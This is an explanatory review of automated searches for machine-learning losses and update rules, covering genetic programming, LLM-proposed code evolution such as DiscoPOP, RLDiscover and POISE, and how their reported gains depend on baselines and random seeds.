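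DQNReg also did well on four Atari games, although the search had used only simple tasks without images. In *Road Runner* it scored 65,516, compared with 39,544 for DQN. The scores for DQN and the other baselines came from older papers, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

The search space behind Lion, an update rule rather than a loss, was larger still. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) allowed 45 mathematical functions and any number of statements. By their formula, there are about 3 × 10^30 programs with just ten statements, five variables and two inputs per statement. Good programs are rare. The best of more than two million random ones was clearly worse than AdamW, the standard optimizer.

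Chen and colleagues started the search from AdamW and repeatedly selected the better programs. Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but skipping duplicates left only 20,000 to 30,000 to test. In early experiments, invalid programs overwhelmed the search until the researchers filtered them out. The researchers also had to simplify the winning program by hand. For instance, it divided a running average of gradients by the square root of that average squared, which just gives the average's sign.

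### A language model as the source of changes

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, replaced the random edits of genetic programming with a language model trained on code. They argued that such a model can imitate the changes people would make because its training data includes many successive versions of programs. According to *Deep Learning-Based Operators for Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024), the model had learned from GitHub to predict a code change from the programmer's short description of it. To mutate a program, the system picked a description at random from a fixed set and applied the change that the model predicted. In the main experiment, this produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs for simulated walking robots.

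Later systems use general chat models and ordinary prompts. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) credits FunSearch (2024) with the general method, in which a language model changes programs, a computer runs and scores them, and the best ones stay in the pool. AlphaEvolve works the same way. In *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024) keep the framework of genetic programming but prompt a language model to carry out its operators.

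Language models have the advantage that they can make much larger changes in a single edit. In the published DiscoPOP log, GPT-4 replaced a fixed sum of two losses with a blend weighted by σ(−ρ) and σ(ρ) in one step. The operations used by Co-Reyes and colleagues don't include a sigmoid, so their search would have to build one from a subtraction, an exponential, an addition and a division. Four random draws from 26 operations give these four in the right order about once in 460,000 tries, not counting the choice of inputs. Evolution can build the sigmoid in stages, but only if the unfinished formulas survive selection.

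A language model also doesn't need a hand-written list of operations. Such a list limits what a search can find, and *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020) had to extend Co-Reyes and colleagues' list to cover policy-gradient losses. GPT-4 could use any function in the programming library. Most of its code also ran, with 14 of the 18 proposals in the log passing the unit test. Sygkounas and colleagues give the ability to write working code as a reason for using language models on complete update rules, where they expect unguided edits to break the links between parts of the code.

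Systems with language models can test fewer candidates than genetic programming because their proposals are better, and the price of each proposal is a reason to do so. According to *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026), these systems often keep only dozens or low hundreds of candidates in the population. For preference losses, training with a candidate takes longer than proposing it. At DiscoPOP's half hour per candidate, 20,000 candidates would take almost 14 months.

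### The pull toward familiar forms

A model that imitates likely human edits may keep returning to the same few designs. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested this in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had a language model change a small program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid result without selection, and counted the different programs that appeared. They also counted the different structures, treating programs as the same if they differed only in details such as "left" instead of "right". For comparison, they repeated the process with random replacement of branches instead of the language model's changes.

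Random mutation visited about 143 structures per chain, while the median chain with the language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, visited about 10. Many of the language model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Asking for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures, about as many as random mutation, while asking for "a small mutation" led to 1.7. The number also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure in a chain, whereas GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 225. The ranking of models is uncertain because Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once in that part of the study.

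These chains lack the scores and the record of earlier attempts that a loss search normally has. The programs were also in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, which no model would have seen much of in training. Programs with different structures can compute the same function. In the Lion search, about 89% of the programs generated by random edits duplicated the function of an earlier one, so random mutation explores fewer distinct functions than a count of structures suggests.

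Still, the results are consistent with the DiscoPOP search, whose seven listed losses all combine the same three familiar losses. Its prompt asked for references to the literature, which probably strengthened the tendency to reuse known losses.

### Five methods on the same problems

The broadest comparison of ways to find reinforcement learning algorithms is that of Goldie and colleagues. They tested five methods:

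- Black-box learning: a neural network serves as the algorithm, and an outer loop tunes its weights.
- Same-size distillation: a new network of equal size learns to copy the outputs of the tuned one.
- Smaller distillation: the copy has layers half as wide.
- Symbolic distillation: genetic programming looks for a formula that matches the network's outputs.
- Language model proposals: OpenAI's o3-mini writes code in a loop modeled on DiscoPOP, with a warm start from a hand-written algorithm.

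They applied these methods to the drift function, the part of PPO that penalizes large changes to the policy. They also applied them to optimizers, which turn gradients into changes to the network's weights. A simple optimizer used only the weights, gradients and running averages of gradients, while OPEN also used information such as a weight's layer, the progress of training and how active each neuron was. Finally, they applied the methods to Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which replaces the whole policy update.

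For most of these, the search used either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or four simplified Atari games from MinAtar. Goldie and colleagues then tested the results on Ant, the four games and five unseen tasks, including other robots and a survival game. When a search used only Ant or only the games, the other setting was also unseen. The table compares the two methods that produce readable formulas.

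| Part learned | Inputs to o3-mini's code | Language model proposals | Symbolic distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift function | 3 | Worst on training tasks, best on unseen ones | About the same as the network |
| Simple optimizer | 9 | Best on both | Weak, with numerical failures on unseen tasks |
| OPEN without memory | 14 | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | 16 | Better than the network on unseen tasks | Not tried |
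| LPG | – | Not tried | Not tried |

Distillation into another network required no further agent training and sometimes improved results on unseen tasks. Same-size copies were safer. Both kinds of copy raised LPG's average score, but distillation failed for OPEN with memory, whose behavior depends on a very long history. Goldie and colleagues could not find a published formula for LPG to give o3-mini as a starting point, and they describe the need for one as a major limitation.

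The proposed optimizers did well on unseen tasks, but their learning rates were tuned separately for each task, including the unseen ones, while the networks had no learning rate to tune. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that this tuning effectively uses some experience from the test tasks.

The paper attributes the drift functions' good results on unseen tasks to their similarity to PPO, but in the published code they are only partly similar. The table gives the ratio of new to old probability at which each function stops training from pushing an action's probability further, with PPO's usual clipping constant of 0.2.

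| Drift function | Good action: stops raising the ratio at | Bad action: stops lowering the ratio at |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini, searched on Ant | No limit | 0.61 |
| o3-mini, searched on MinAtar | 1.19 | No limit |

The function for Ant penalizes the square of the amount by which the log-ratio exceeds 0.2. For a good action, this penalty never cancels more than 60% of the incentive to keep raising the action's probability. The function for MinAtar multiplies a positive penalty by the advantage and then sets negative values to zero, which removes the penalty for bad actions. Each function therefore lacks one of PPO's two limits.

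Feedback also seems to have helped little in the Ant search. The final function is identical to the first working proposal in the published conversation. That proposal scored 0.975, compared with 0.970 for PPO, and the later ones apparently didn't beat it.

Goldie and colleagues attribute the failure on OPEN to the number of inputs, which o3-mini could not use properly even with explanations. Many of its proposals caused errors. The best one for Ant contains two serious mistakes. It multiplies each update by 1 minus the layer's position, a factor that equals 0 in the last layer, so that layer never learns. It also divides by a neuron's activity plus 0.0000001, so weights leading to an inactive neuron can receive enormous random changes. The example optimizer in the prompt also divides by activity, so the second mistake is partly due to the prompt. With memory, o3-mini had even more inputs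 but did well, because its best proposal stayed close to Adam, the optimizer it started from. Later attempts to use more of the inputs made the results much worse.

The next table gives Goldie and colleagues' ratings of the five methods. "Experience" means the agents' experience in the training tasks during the search.

| Method | Readable? | Experience needed | Search time | Running time | Scaling to complex algorithms |
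|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | Hardly | A lot | Long | Long | Best of the five |
| Same-size distillation | Hardly | None beyond the original network's | Long | Long | Good |
| Smaller distillation | Hardly | None beyond the original network's | Moderate | Moderate | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | Partly | None beyond the original network's | Moderate to long | Short | Poor |
| Language model proposals | Yes | Little | Short | Short | Moderate |

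Each search ran only once, so the ratings could change with other random seeds. o3-mini also dates from early 2025, and newer models may handle many inputs better.

The study doesn't settle how language models compare with genetic programming, because it didn't test direct symbolic search. Symbolic distillation uses genetic programming, but it scores a formula on how well it imitates a network rather than how well it trains an agent. Even a perfect imitation will therefore be poor if the network is poor, as the simple optimizer was on Ant.

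### An evolved preference loss

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* searches for preference losses without a language model. It represents parts of the loss as small neural networks and tunes them with evolution strategies, which try random variations of the weights. Each step trains 256 agents with slightly different losses. The agents learn from pairs of recorded walks, and their task is to make a simulated ant walk without using one of its legs. The simulator computes the true reward, so no language model has to judge the results.

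The evolved losses did best when the data were bad. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO reached a reward of 1,519, the best hand-designed method reached 2,049, and the loss evolved for this setting reached 3,417. The agent that supplied the good examples scored 3,900.

The researchers then used the evolved losses to train language models. The losses with a fixed logistic curve were close to CPO, a known relative of DPO, and performed like it. Those with an evolved curve had been the best on the ant but performed poorly on language models. The researchers suspect that these losses had adapted too closely to the ant data. The search had also covered only a narrow range of log-probabilities, and the networks' curves were irregular outside it. A short formula from a language model can also be a bad loss, but it is less likely to behave erratically on values that didn't occur during the search.

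An idea the researchers took from the experiments did carry over. They wrote a loss by hand that first trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, then gradually shifts to comparing chosen answers with rejected ones. In three tests on language models, its best version won 35% to 42% of comparisons with GPT-4, against 31% to 38% for DPO. With length control, it led in two tests and DPO led in one. GPT-4's fifth logged proposal for DiscoPOP had been similar, with ρ as a stand-in for time.

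### How much the evolutionary loop adds

A search with a language model combines the model's knowledge with a procedure for building on good candidates. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much the procedure contributes in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. In the simpler of their two baselines, a language model writes many programs independently and the best one is kept. In the other, called sequential conditioned sampling, the prompt also includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

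Gideoni and colleagues compared independent and sequential sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. On ten programming tasks in which the goal is a good approximate solution, each baseline won eight. In ten machine learning competitions, independent sampling beat AIDE, a specialized system, in only two, while sequential sampling beat it in six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem because of the cost, so single results could be luck.

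The setup of a problem mattered more than the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one mathematical problem to allow a larger class of solutions, all three methods improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482, where lower is better. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which reached the best known result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with hints but in only one of three without them.

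*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* disputes part of this. It points out that the baselines don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area, and reports that they do worse in three more areas. Its own method, which it describes as simpler, is competitive with the evolutionary systems. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which simple method to use, rather than whether a complicated one is necessary.

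None of these tasks was a search for a loss. The closest evidence is Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, in which GPT-4 found fewer improvements when it didn't see the scores. Feedback therefore seems to help with losses, though it doesn't require a population or crossover. Two million random programs generated without selection failed to match AdamW, whereas independent samples from a language model can compete with an evolutionary system. The model's training apparently does much of what selection does in genetic programming.

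A test of the mutation operator must keep the search loop the same and change only the source of the edits. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) does this for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Replacing the language model's mutations with random changes to branches made the formulas less accurate, on average over five runs on two datasets. This result supports using the language model, but formulas take moments to score, so a search could try many more random edits for the same money. In a search for losses, nearly all the money goes to training, so the fair comparison is between equal numbers of candidates.

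No one seems to have published a test of this kind for losses. Such a test would have to start both searches from the same loss, give them the same number of inner training runs and repeat them with several random seeds. Using the tasks of Co-Reyes and colleagues would make it practical. At one processor-hour per candidate, ten searches of 100 candidates with each operator would take about 2,000 processor-hours, less than a tenth of what one of the original searches took.

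## Losses and update rules proposed for control tasks

In control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk, the simulator computes the reward. The main difficulty is chance, because the same program can master a task in one training run and learn nothing in another that differs only in its random seed. Reported gains also depend on how good the starting code was. Both problems affect two searches from 2026. Li and colleagues edited the parts of standard algorithms, while Sygkounas and colleagues banned those parts and had a language model write complete update rules.

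### How RLDiscover edits an algorithm

RLDiscover, the system that Li and colleagues built, starts from working code for SAC, PPO or DQN. SAC and PPO train an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. DQN has only a critic and takes the action with the highest estimate. The proposer, a language model that the paper leaves unnamed, can rewrite five functions:

- The encoding of observations before they reach the networks.
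- The value target, which is the number that the critic learns to predict.
- The critic loss, which is a squared error in the starting code.
- The policy loss, which trains the actor.
- The exploration bonus, which changes the reward to encourage the agent to try new things.

For DQN, only changes to the encoding, the critic loss and the bonus affect training, because the training program never calls the policy loss and always uses the standard value target. Unlike the losses in the DiscoPOP search, each function also receives the current training step and the total number of steps, so its behavior can change during training.

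In the first phase, each batch of ten candidates changes a single function. RLDiscover chooses the function with a multi-armed bandit, a standard method for dividing trials among options whose payoffs are unknown. It picks the function with the highest value of

average gain + c · √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of batches so far and n is the number spent on this function. The gain is the batch's relative improvement over the best earlier version of the function, or zero if there is no improvement. The factor c equals √2/√(1 + t/5), so it shrinks as the search goes on and is 0.82 after ten batches. At that point, a function with three batches and an average gain of 20% has a value of 0.92, while a function with one batch and no gain has a value of 1.24 and gets the next batch. Early in the search, the rule therefore mostly spreads batches across the functions. RLDiscover stops editing a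 function after several batches in a row with gains below 2%.

It then combines the best versions of the five functions, starting with the one that raised the score most, and keeps each replacement only if the score doesn't fall. In the second phase, the proposer can change any number of functions at once. Its prompt includes short notes on what distinguished earlier winners and what failed.

Candidates go through three stages of testing. The table gives averages for SAC on six locomotion tasks.

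| Stage | Training steps | Seeds | Candidates | GPU time per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1 | 230 | 37 hours |
| 2 | 200,000 | 2 | about 18 | 21 hours |
| 3 | 1 million | 3 | 5 | 29 hours |

The best candidate of each round advances to the second stage as long as places remain. Others advance only if they beat the first-stage score of the program that currently leads the second stage. Fully training all 230 candidates would take about 1,330 GPU-hours instead of 87.

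The benefit of the bandit and the division into functions is less clear. Li and colleagues ran three searches per setting on four SAC tasks and measured fitness as the return (the total reward in an episode) on a scale where 1 is a fixed upper reference. The full method averaged 0.784, compared with 0.762 when every edit could rewrite the whole program and 0.758 without the first phase. On several tasks, these differences are smaller than the variation between searches. A simpler search that used the same computing time to train just 13 candidates in full averaged 0.700 on the SAC tasks but beat the full method on both PPO tasks.

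### Gains from weak and strong starting code

The final programs had a higher average return than the starting code on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. In separate searches, Li and colleagues started from open-source SAC programs instead of their own code.

| Starting code | Tasks | Median gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own SAC | 17 | 39.8% | 0.9% | 363-fold |
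| Own PPO | 5 | 83.6% | 10.4% | 259% |
| Own DQN | 4 | 32.1% | 4.7% | 161% |
| Open-source SAC | 9 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 27.3% |

The two SAC medians cover different tasks. On the nine tasks that both sets of searches used, the median gain from the weaker code was 20.1%, which is the fair figure to compare with 2.6%.

The clearest example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where the search raised the return of the group's own SAC from 5,094 to 9,054, a gain of 78%. CleanRL, the open-source program, scored 11,002 before evolution and 11,065 after. Across the nine tasks, the programs evolved from the weaker code beat the unmodified open-source code on five and lost on four, with a median difference of 0.4%. The search therefore improved the weak code about as much as replacing it with a good public implementation would have.

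A strong starting program leaves less room for improvement. On the simulated walking task Ant, evolution improved on CleanRL by 27% but on the group's own code by only 1.4%. However, six of the nine gains over open-source code are smaller than the combined spread of the training runs before and after evolution.

Li and colleagues also tested four of the evolved SAC programs, each on eight new tasks that were not used in the search that produced it. Two programs beat the group's own SAC on seven of the eight tasks, a third on six and the last on two, so the changes are not all tailored to one task. However, this test again used the weaker baseline. The best of the four programs, which came from a search on a humanoid robot, would beat the unmodified open-source code on only three of its eight new tasks.

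### Three seeds per program

Each final score is the average of three training runs, with seeds 0, 42 and 123. The largest gains are on robot-arm tasks where the starting code had almost completely failed.

| Task | Returns before evolution | Returns after evolution | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 6, 5, 5 | 240, 4,459, 776 | 363-fold |
| Pick up and place an object | 7, 10, 4 | 2.9, 2,887, 3.9 | 141-fold |
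| Insert a peg | 26, 5, 3,425 | 4,607, 3, 4,617 | 167% |
| Open a door | 3,621, 3,445, 1,652 | 381, 4,482, 4,437 | 6.7% |

The 141-fold gain comes from a single successful run. In the peg task, one run succeeded before evolution and two afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues recommend interpreting such results as a solution that sometimes trains, not as a stable improvement.

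In 11 of the 26 combinations, the worst run of the evolved program beat the best run of the starting code. With three runs of each and no real difference between them, this would happen one time in 20, or in about one of the 26 combinations. Many of the improvements over the group's own code are therefore real. They are most consistent for PPO, where the result held on four of five tasks, compared with seven of 17 for SAC and none of four for DQN.

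The reported scores are still somewhat too favorable because each program was selected as the best of five finalists. The group then retrained the selected programs and reported the new scores, which were slightly lower than the ones used for selection for seven of the nine PPO and DQN programs. But the new runs used the same three seeds. A seed determines a network's initial weights, among other things, so a program that happened to suit those weights could benefit from them again.

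MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, is the only task with new seeds. The evolved DQN program reached the top in eight of ten runs, including six of the seven with new seeds, while the starting code failed in all ten. The evolved program had looked much worse in an earlier average over three runs, which included two failures.

### A critic loss that adapts to its errors

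The most common change replaces the critic's squared error with a robust loss, which limits the influence of large errors. It appears in 16 of the 17 SAC programs, all five PPO programs and three of the four DQN programs. In nine of the SAC programs, the loss also adjusts to the size of recent errors. The version from a search on a walking task looks like this, slightly simplified:

```
error = q_predicted - q_target
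delta = 0.99 * delta + 0.01 * quantile(abs(error), 0.9)
loss  = where(abs(error) < delta,
              error**2 / (2 * delta),
              abs(error) - delta / 2)
loss  = where(error > 0, tau * loss, (1 - tau) * loss)
```

The third statement is a form of the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If delta is 2, the slope before the last line is 0.5 for an error of 1 and 1 for an error of 10. The larger error's slope is therefore twice as large, whereas with a squared error it would be ten times as large. Limiting the influence of large errors matters because the critic's targets come partly from its own estimates, which are unreliable early in training.

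The second line moves delta slowly toward the 90th percentile of the current errors, so roughly the largest tenth of errors fall in the linear part. This update also makes the loss less sensitive to the scale of the reward. If all rewards were ten times larger, delta would grow with the errors and the slope of the Huber part would stay the same.

The last line weights overestimates more heavily than underestimates. The weight tau lies between 0.55 and 0.75 and rises when SAC's two critics disagree more than usual. At the middle value of 0.65, an overestimate counts almost twice as much as an equal underestimate. If the target is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, a critic trained with squared error learns to predict 5, while one trained with this loss would predict 3.5, provided both errors are in the quadratic part. DQNReg, which was found by genetic programming, also lowers value estimates,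 but in a different way.

Researchers used robust critic losses long before this, including in the 2015 version of DQN, but they disagree about how much these losses help. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) trained DQN with Adam, a newer optimizer than DQN's original one, and found that the squared error did much better than the Huber loss on small control tasks and simplified Atari games. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) did not find this advantage in its Atari experiments. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) built the Huber loss into a different value-learning method, which did far better than DQN on four of five small tasks. The paper also argues that DQN's clipped error only superficially resembles a Huber loss. The best critic loss therefore seems to depend on the optimizer and the rest of the algorithm.

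The count of 16 out of 17 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Every candidate came from the same kind of prompt, and a robust loss is an obvious suggestion when a language model must rewrite a squared error. If most proposed critic losses were robust, most winners would have one even if it made no difference. Li and colleagues don't report how common robust losses were among the losing candidates, and they didn't put the squared error back into a finished program to see how much its return would drop. Some of the replacements change little. The SAC program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, uses a Huber loss with delta fixed at 10, which is a scaled squared error for all errors below 10 in magnitude.

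### Value targets that change during training

SAC trains two critics because a single one tends to overestimate. Its target uses the lower of the two estimates, which is cautious but can discourage the agent from exploring. In 12 of the 17 evolved SAC programs, the amount of caution changes over the course of training. One driving program uses

w · min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − w) · (Q₁ + Q₂)/2

where w rises from 0.5 at the start of training to 1 at the end. If the critics' estimates are 8 and 12, this gives 9 at first and 8 at the end. The walking program with the adaptive critic loss goes further and uses the *higher* estimate for the first 30% of training, then gradually moves to the lower one. By the end, its target is ordinary SAC's again, apart from a possible penalty for disagreement between the critics.

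Li and colleagues report that locomotion programs start optimistic and become cautious, while programs for robot arms and driving usually do the reverse. Their list of programs only partly supports the claim about robot arms and driving. The driving program above becomes more cautious, another uses a fixed blend, and a door-opening program becomes less optimistic over time.

They also write that nobody had proposed such a schedule for SAC. The particular curves may be new, but earlier work had already used the principle. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) writes the target as the critics' mean plus β times their spread, where β = −1/√2 gives the lower estimate and β = 0 gives the mean. (This β is unrelated to the one in preference losses.) In this notation, the driving program's schedule moves β from −0.35 to −0.71. An earlier algorithm,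 TOP, used a bandit to switch between a cautious and an optimistic β. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a gradual change in pessimism on a variant of SAC.

How a program measures time seems to affect whether it transfers to other tasks. The program that improved performance on only two of eight new tasks used fixed step numbers. One that transferred better used the share of training completed, so its schedule scales with the length of the run. The two programs also differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

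### Update rules without value estimates

Sygkounas and colleagues' prompt forbids temporal-difference errors, actor–critic methods, policy gradients and bootstrapping (computing a target from the network's own estimates). The policy network, its optimizer and the number of training steps stay the same for every candidate. The proposer writes the rest of the learning procedure.

New candidates come from two operators. In a macro mutation, the language model receives a program with its training records and error messages, rewrites exactly one major mechanism, and must use those records and messages to justify the change. In a crossover, it receives two programs with their results and combines the stronger parts of each. The search also considers how much programs differ, using the Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. The best fitness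 was 0.65 to 0.69 when this distance had a medium weight, compared with 0.50 when the search ignored it and 0.56 at full weight.

Fitness is the average score on five tasks, with each score scaled from 0 to 1. For each training run, the program tests the agent every 5,000 steps and keeps only the highest return, so an agent that does well once and then collapses gets the same score as one that stays good. Keeping the highest return also rewards luck, because a run of a million steps has 200 tests. If an agent's skill stayed constant and its test results varied independently around it, the best result would on average be 2.7 standard deviations above that skill level.

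The choice of language model made a large difference. Two searches with GPT-5.2 reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69, while two with Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.37 to 0.47. Sygkounas and colleagues selected two algorithms for further tests, both of which rely on planning.

The first, CG-FPD, learns a model that predicts the result of an action. It uses the model to simulate many short action sequences, scores them by predicted reward and the risk of ending the episode, and then searches further near the best ones. The policy learns to copy the average of the sequences' first actions, weighted by score. For example, if two sequences score 1 and 0 and the temperature is 0.5, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If their first actions are +1 and −1, the policy learns to output 0.76.

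The second, DF-CWP-CP, also predicts short sequences, but it improves the policy directly by computing gradients through the predictions. It gives less weight to predictions it rates as unreliable and favors states where the agent's actions make a difference.

The table gives the average best return over five runs for each method. SAC handles only continuous actions and DQN only discrete ones, so they share a column. The table leaves out two easy balancing tasks on which all the methods reached the maximum return.

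| Task | Used in the search? | PPO | DQN or SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Yes | 247 | 250 (DQN) | 241 | 261 |
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | −148 (DQN) | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −64 | −62 (DQN) | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 | 4,989 (SAC) | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 88 (SAC) | 248 | 220 |
| Reacher | No | −3.2 | −2.1 (SAC) | −2.7 | −5.4 |
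| Walker2d | No | 3,163 | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 | −25.5 (SAC) | −27.2 | −39.9 |

The evolved algorithms clearly win on MountainCar and Swimmer, and Swimmer was not used in the search. They are far behind SAC on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, even though this SAC baseline is weak. It scored 4,989 on HalfCheetah, less than half of what CleanRL scored in the RLDiscover tests. The evolved algorithms also benefited from hyperparameter tuning after the search, with ranges that a language model suggested.

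Ordinary DQN scored 250 on LunarLander and 500 on CartPole here, while RLDiscover's evolved DQN programs scored 175 and 451. The scores aren't fully comparable, because those for ordinary DQN are best results during training and the LunarLander runs were twice as long. Still, they suggest that much of RLDiscover's improvement over DQN also comes from comparison with a weak baseline.

Scoring an algorithm by its best return during training ignores any later decline. The learning curves show that both planning algorithms often reached a high return and then lost some of it. When Sygkounas and colleagues added a learned value estimate to CG-FPD's planner, the best returns fell on all three tasks in their table, including from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, but the results varied less between runs. A fitness score based on returns at the end of training might have favored this version.

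Sygkounas and colleagues describe the algorithms as new combinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new forms of update. The details support this view, since learned environment models, planning and copying a planner's actions are all established techniques. The prompt excluded cross-entropy methods and imitation learning, but CG-FPD refines its plans with the cross-entropy method and trains its policy to imitate them.

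### Rewards for imitation and rules for games

Some searches target other parts of a learning algorithm. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write the function that turns an agent's resemblance to an expert into a reward. Its input x estimates the log-ratio of how often the expert and the agent take an action in a given state. After 200 candidates on one simplified Atari game, the winner was 0.5 · σ(x) · (tanh(x) + 1), or equivalently σ(x) · σ(2x). This reward stays between 0 and 1 and is almost zero for clearly unexpert behavior. Over 16 seeds, the method using it, DAIL, beat the older reward functions on the other games and on most measures for simulated robots. It beat GAIL, the best older method in the search, under three of five ways of regularizing the network that estimates x. A second search found functions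 of nearly the same shape. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* evolved rules for finding strategies in games such as poker. Its tests are deterministic, so the results aren't due to seed noise, and one evolved rule came closest to unbeatable play in 15 of 18 games. The researchers then removed several of that rule's mechanisms by hand. Compared with the full rule, the simpler one typically left an opponent about six times as much to exploit on the four games used in the search, but about 24% less on the other games. Much of the complexity had therefore helped only on the games used for selection. These results come from a single search, and the rule ignores the first 500 of 1,000 rounds when it averages its strategies, a constant that may suit only runs of that length.

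### Value losses and policy losses compared

Most of the evolved SAC programs have a new critic loss and a new value target, but at least four only add a small action penalty to the standard policy loss. The proposer reworked the clipped policy loss in all five PPO programs. Each adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy, a penalty that Schulman and colleagues had tested as an alternative to clipping. Four also narrow the clipping range during training.

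All five also use dual clipping, an existing variant of PPO that limits the correction when a bad action has become much more likely. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5, PPO's ordinary objective is −5. Dual clipping with a limit of 3 raises this to −3 and makes the slope zero, so one extreme case can't dominate an update. A robust critic loss reduces the influence of extreme cases but doesn't remove it.

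The PPO improvements are the most consistent across seeds, but they can't be credited to the policy loss because all five functions changed in every PPO program. The same problem affects the robot-arm results for SAC. Those programs compute task-specific distances and directions from the observations, and most reward the agent for getting closer to the goal. These changes make the task easier to learn, so they, rather than a new loss, could account for much of the gain.

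There is somewhat more evidence for value learning, since robust losses and changing targets appeared in searches that started from both weak and strong SAC code. However, the median gain from the strong code was only 2.6% for all five functions together. Sygkounas and colleagues' attempt to do without value estimates also suggests that they are worth keeping, at least on the harder running and walking tasks.

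## Losses proposed for training language models by reinforcement learning

A program can check the final answer to a math problem, so a language model can be trained on math by reinforcement learning without an LLM judge. Developers usually do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or one of its variants. In POISE, a system built by Xia and colleagues, a language model rewrites GRPO itself. In most other work from 2026, agents change the rewards, data or training settings but keep GRPO's formula largely the same.

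### How GRPO compares answers

GRPO replaces PPO's critic with a comparison of several answers to the same problem, which saves memory. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, describe the change as a turning point for training models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and answer i with reward r_i gets the advantage

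A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of the answer gets the same advantage, which then enters PPO's clipped formula.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward μ is then 0.25, and the standard deviation σ is √(0.25 · 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 2.65. If a share p of the answers is correct, σ is √(p(1 − p)) and each correct answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows as correct answers become rarer. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

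Researchers have revised this formula by hand many times. Dr. GRPO (2025) omits the division by σ. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) also omits it, so a lone correct answer among eight gets an advantage of 7/8. DAPO (2025) keeps both μ and σ. According to *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), DAPO averages the loss over all tokens in the group instead of answer by answer, and typically clips the probability ratio at 0.80 and 1.28, which leaves more room for increases than PPO's usual 1.20. DAPO also keeps sampling problems until each group contains both better and worse answers.

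### The POISE search

POISE keeps every algorithm it has tried in an archive. Each entry contains the proposal, its code, the training curves and test scores, a written reflection on why it worked or failed, and a link to the algorithm it came from. To choose which algorithms to develop further, the program adds up four weighted terms:

- whether the algorithm offers a combination of test scores that no other algorithm beats across the board,
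- its average performance,
- how different it is from the others,
- how much its descendants are likely to improve on it.

The last term comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It learns from the gains achieved by the best descendants of earlier algorithms, giving less weight to distant descendants.

For each chosen parent, the proposer receives the reflection, a selection of other archive entries and, where available, ideas from published papers. It writes several proposals, and a screening step ranks them by consistency, feasibility, novelty and expected improvement. Only the top proposal proceeds to training. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro writes all the proposals, code and reflections.

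Each inner training run starts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, and uses 5,000 problems from the harder levels of the MATH dataset. The model writes eight answers per problem and goes through the problems eight times. The learning rate and the other shared settings stay fixed. In the main search, Xia and colleagues evaluated GRPO and 63 descendants. Twenty-four descendants scored higher than GRPO, 14 of them by less than a point.

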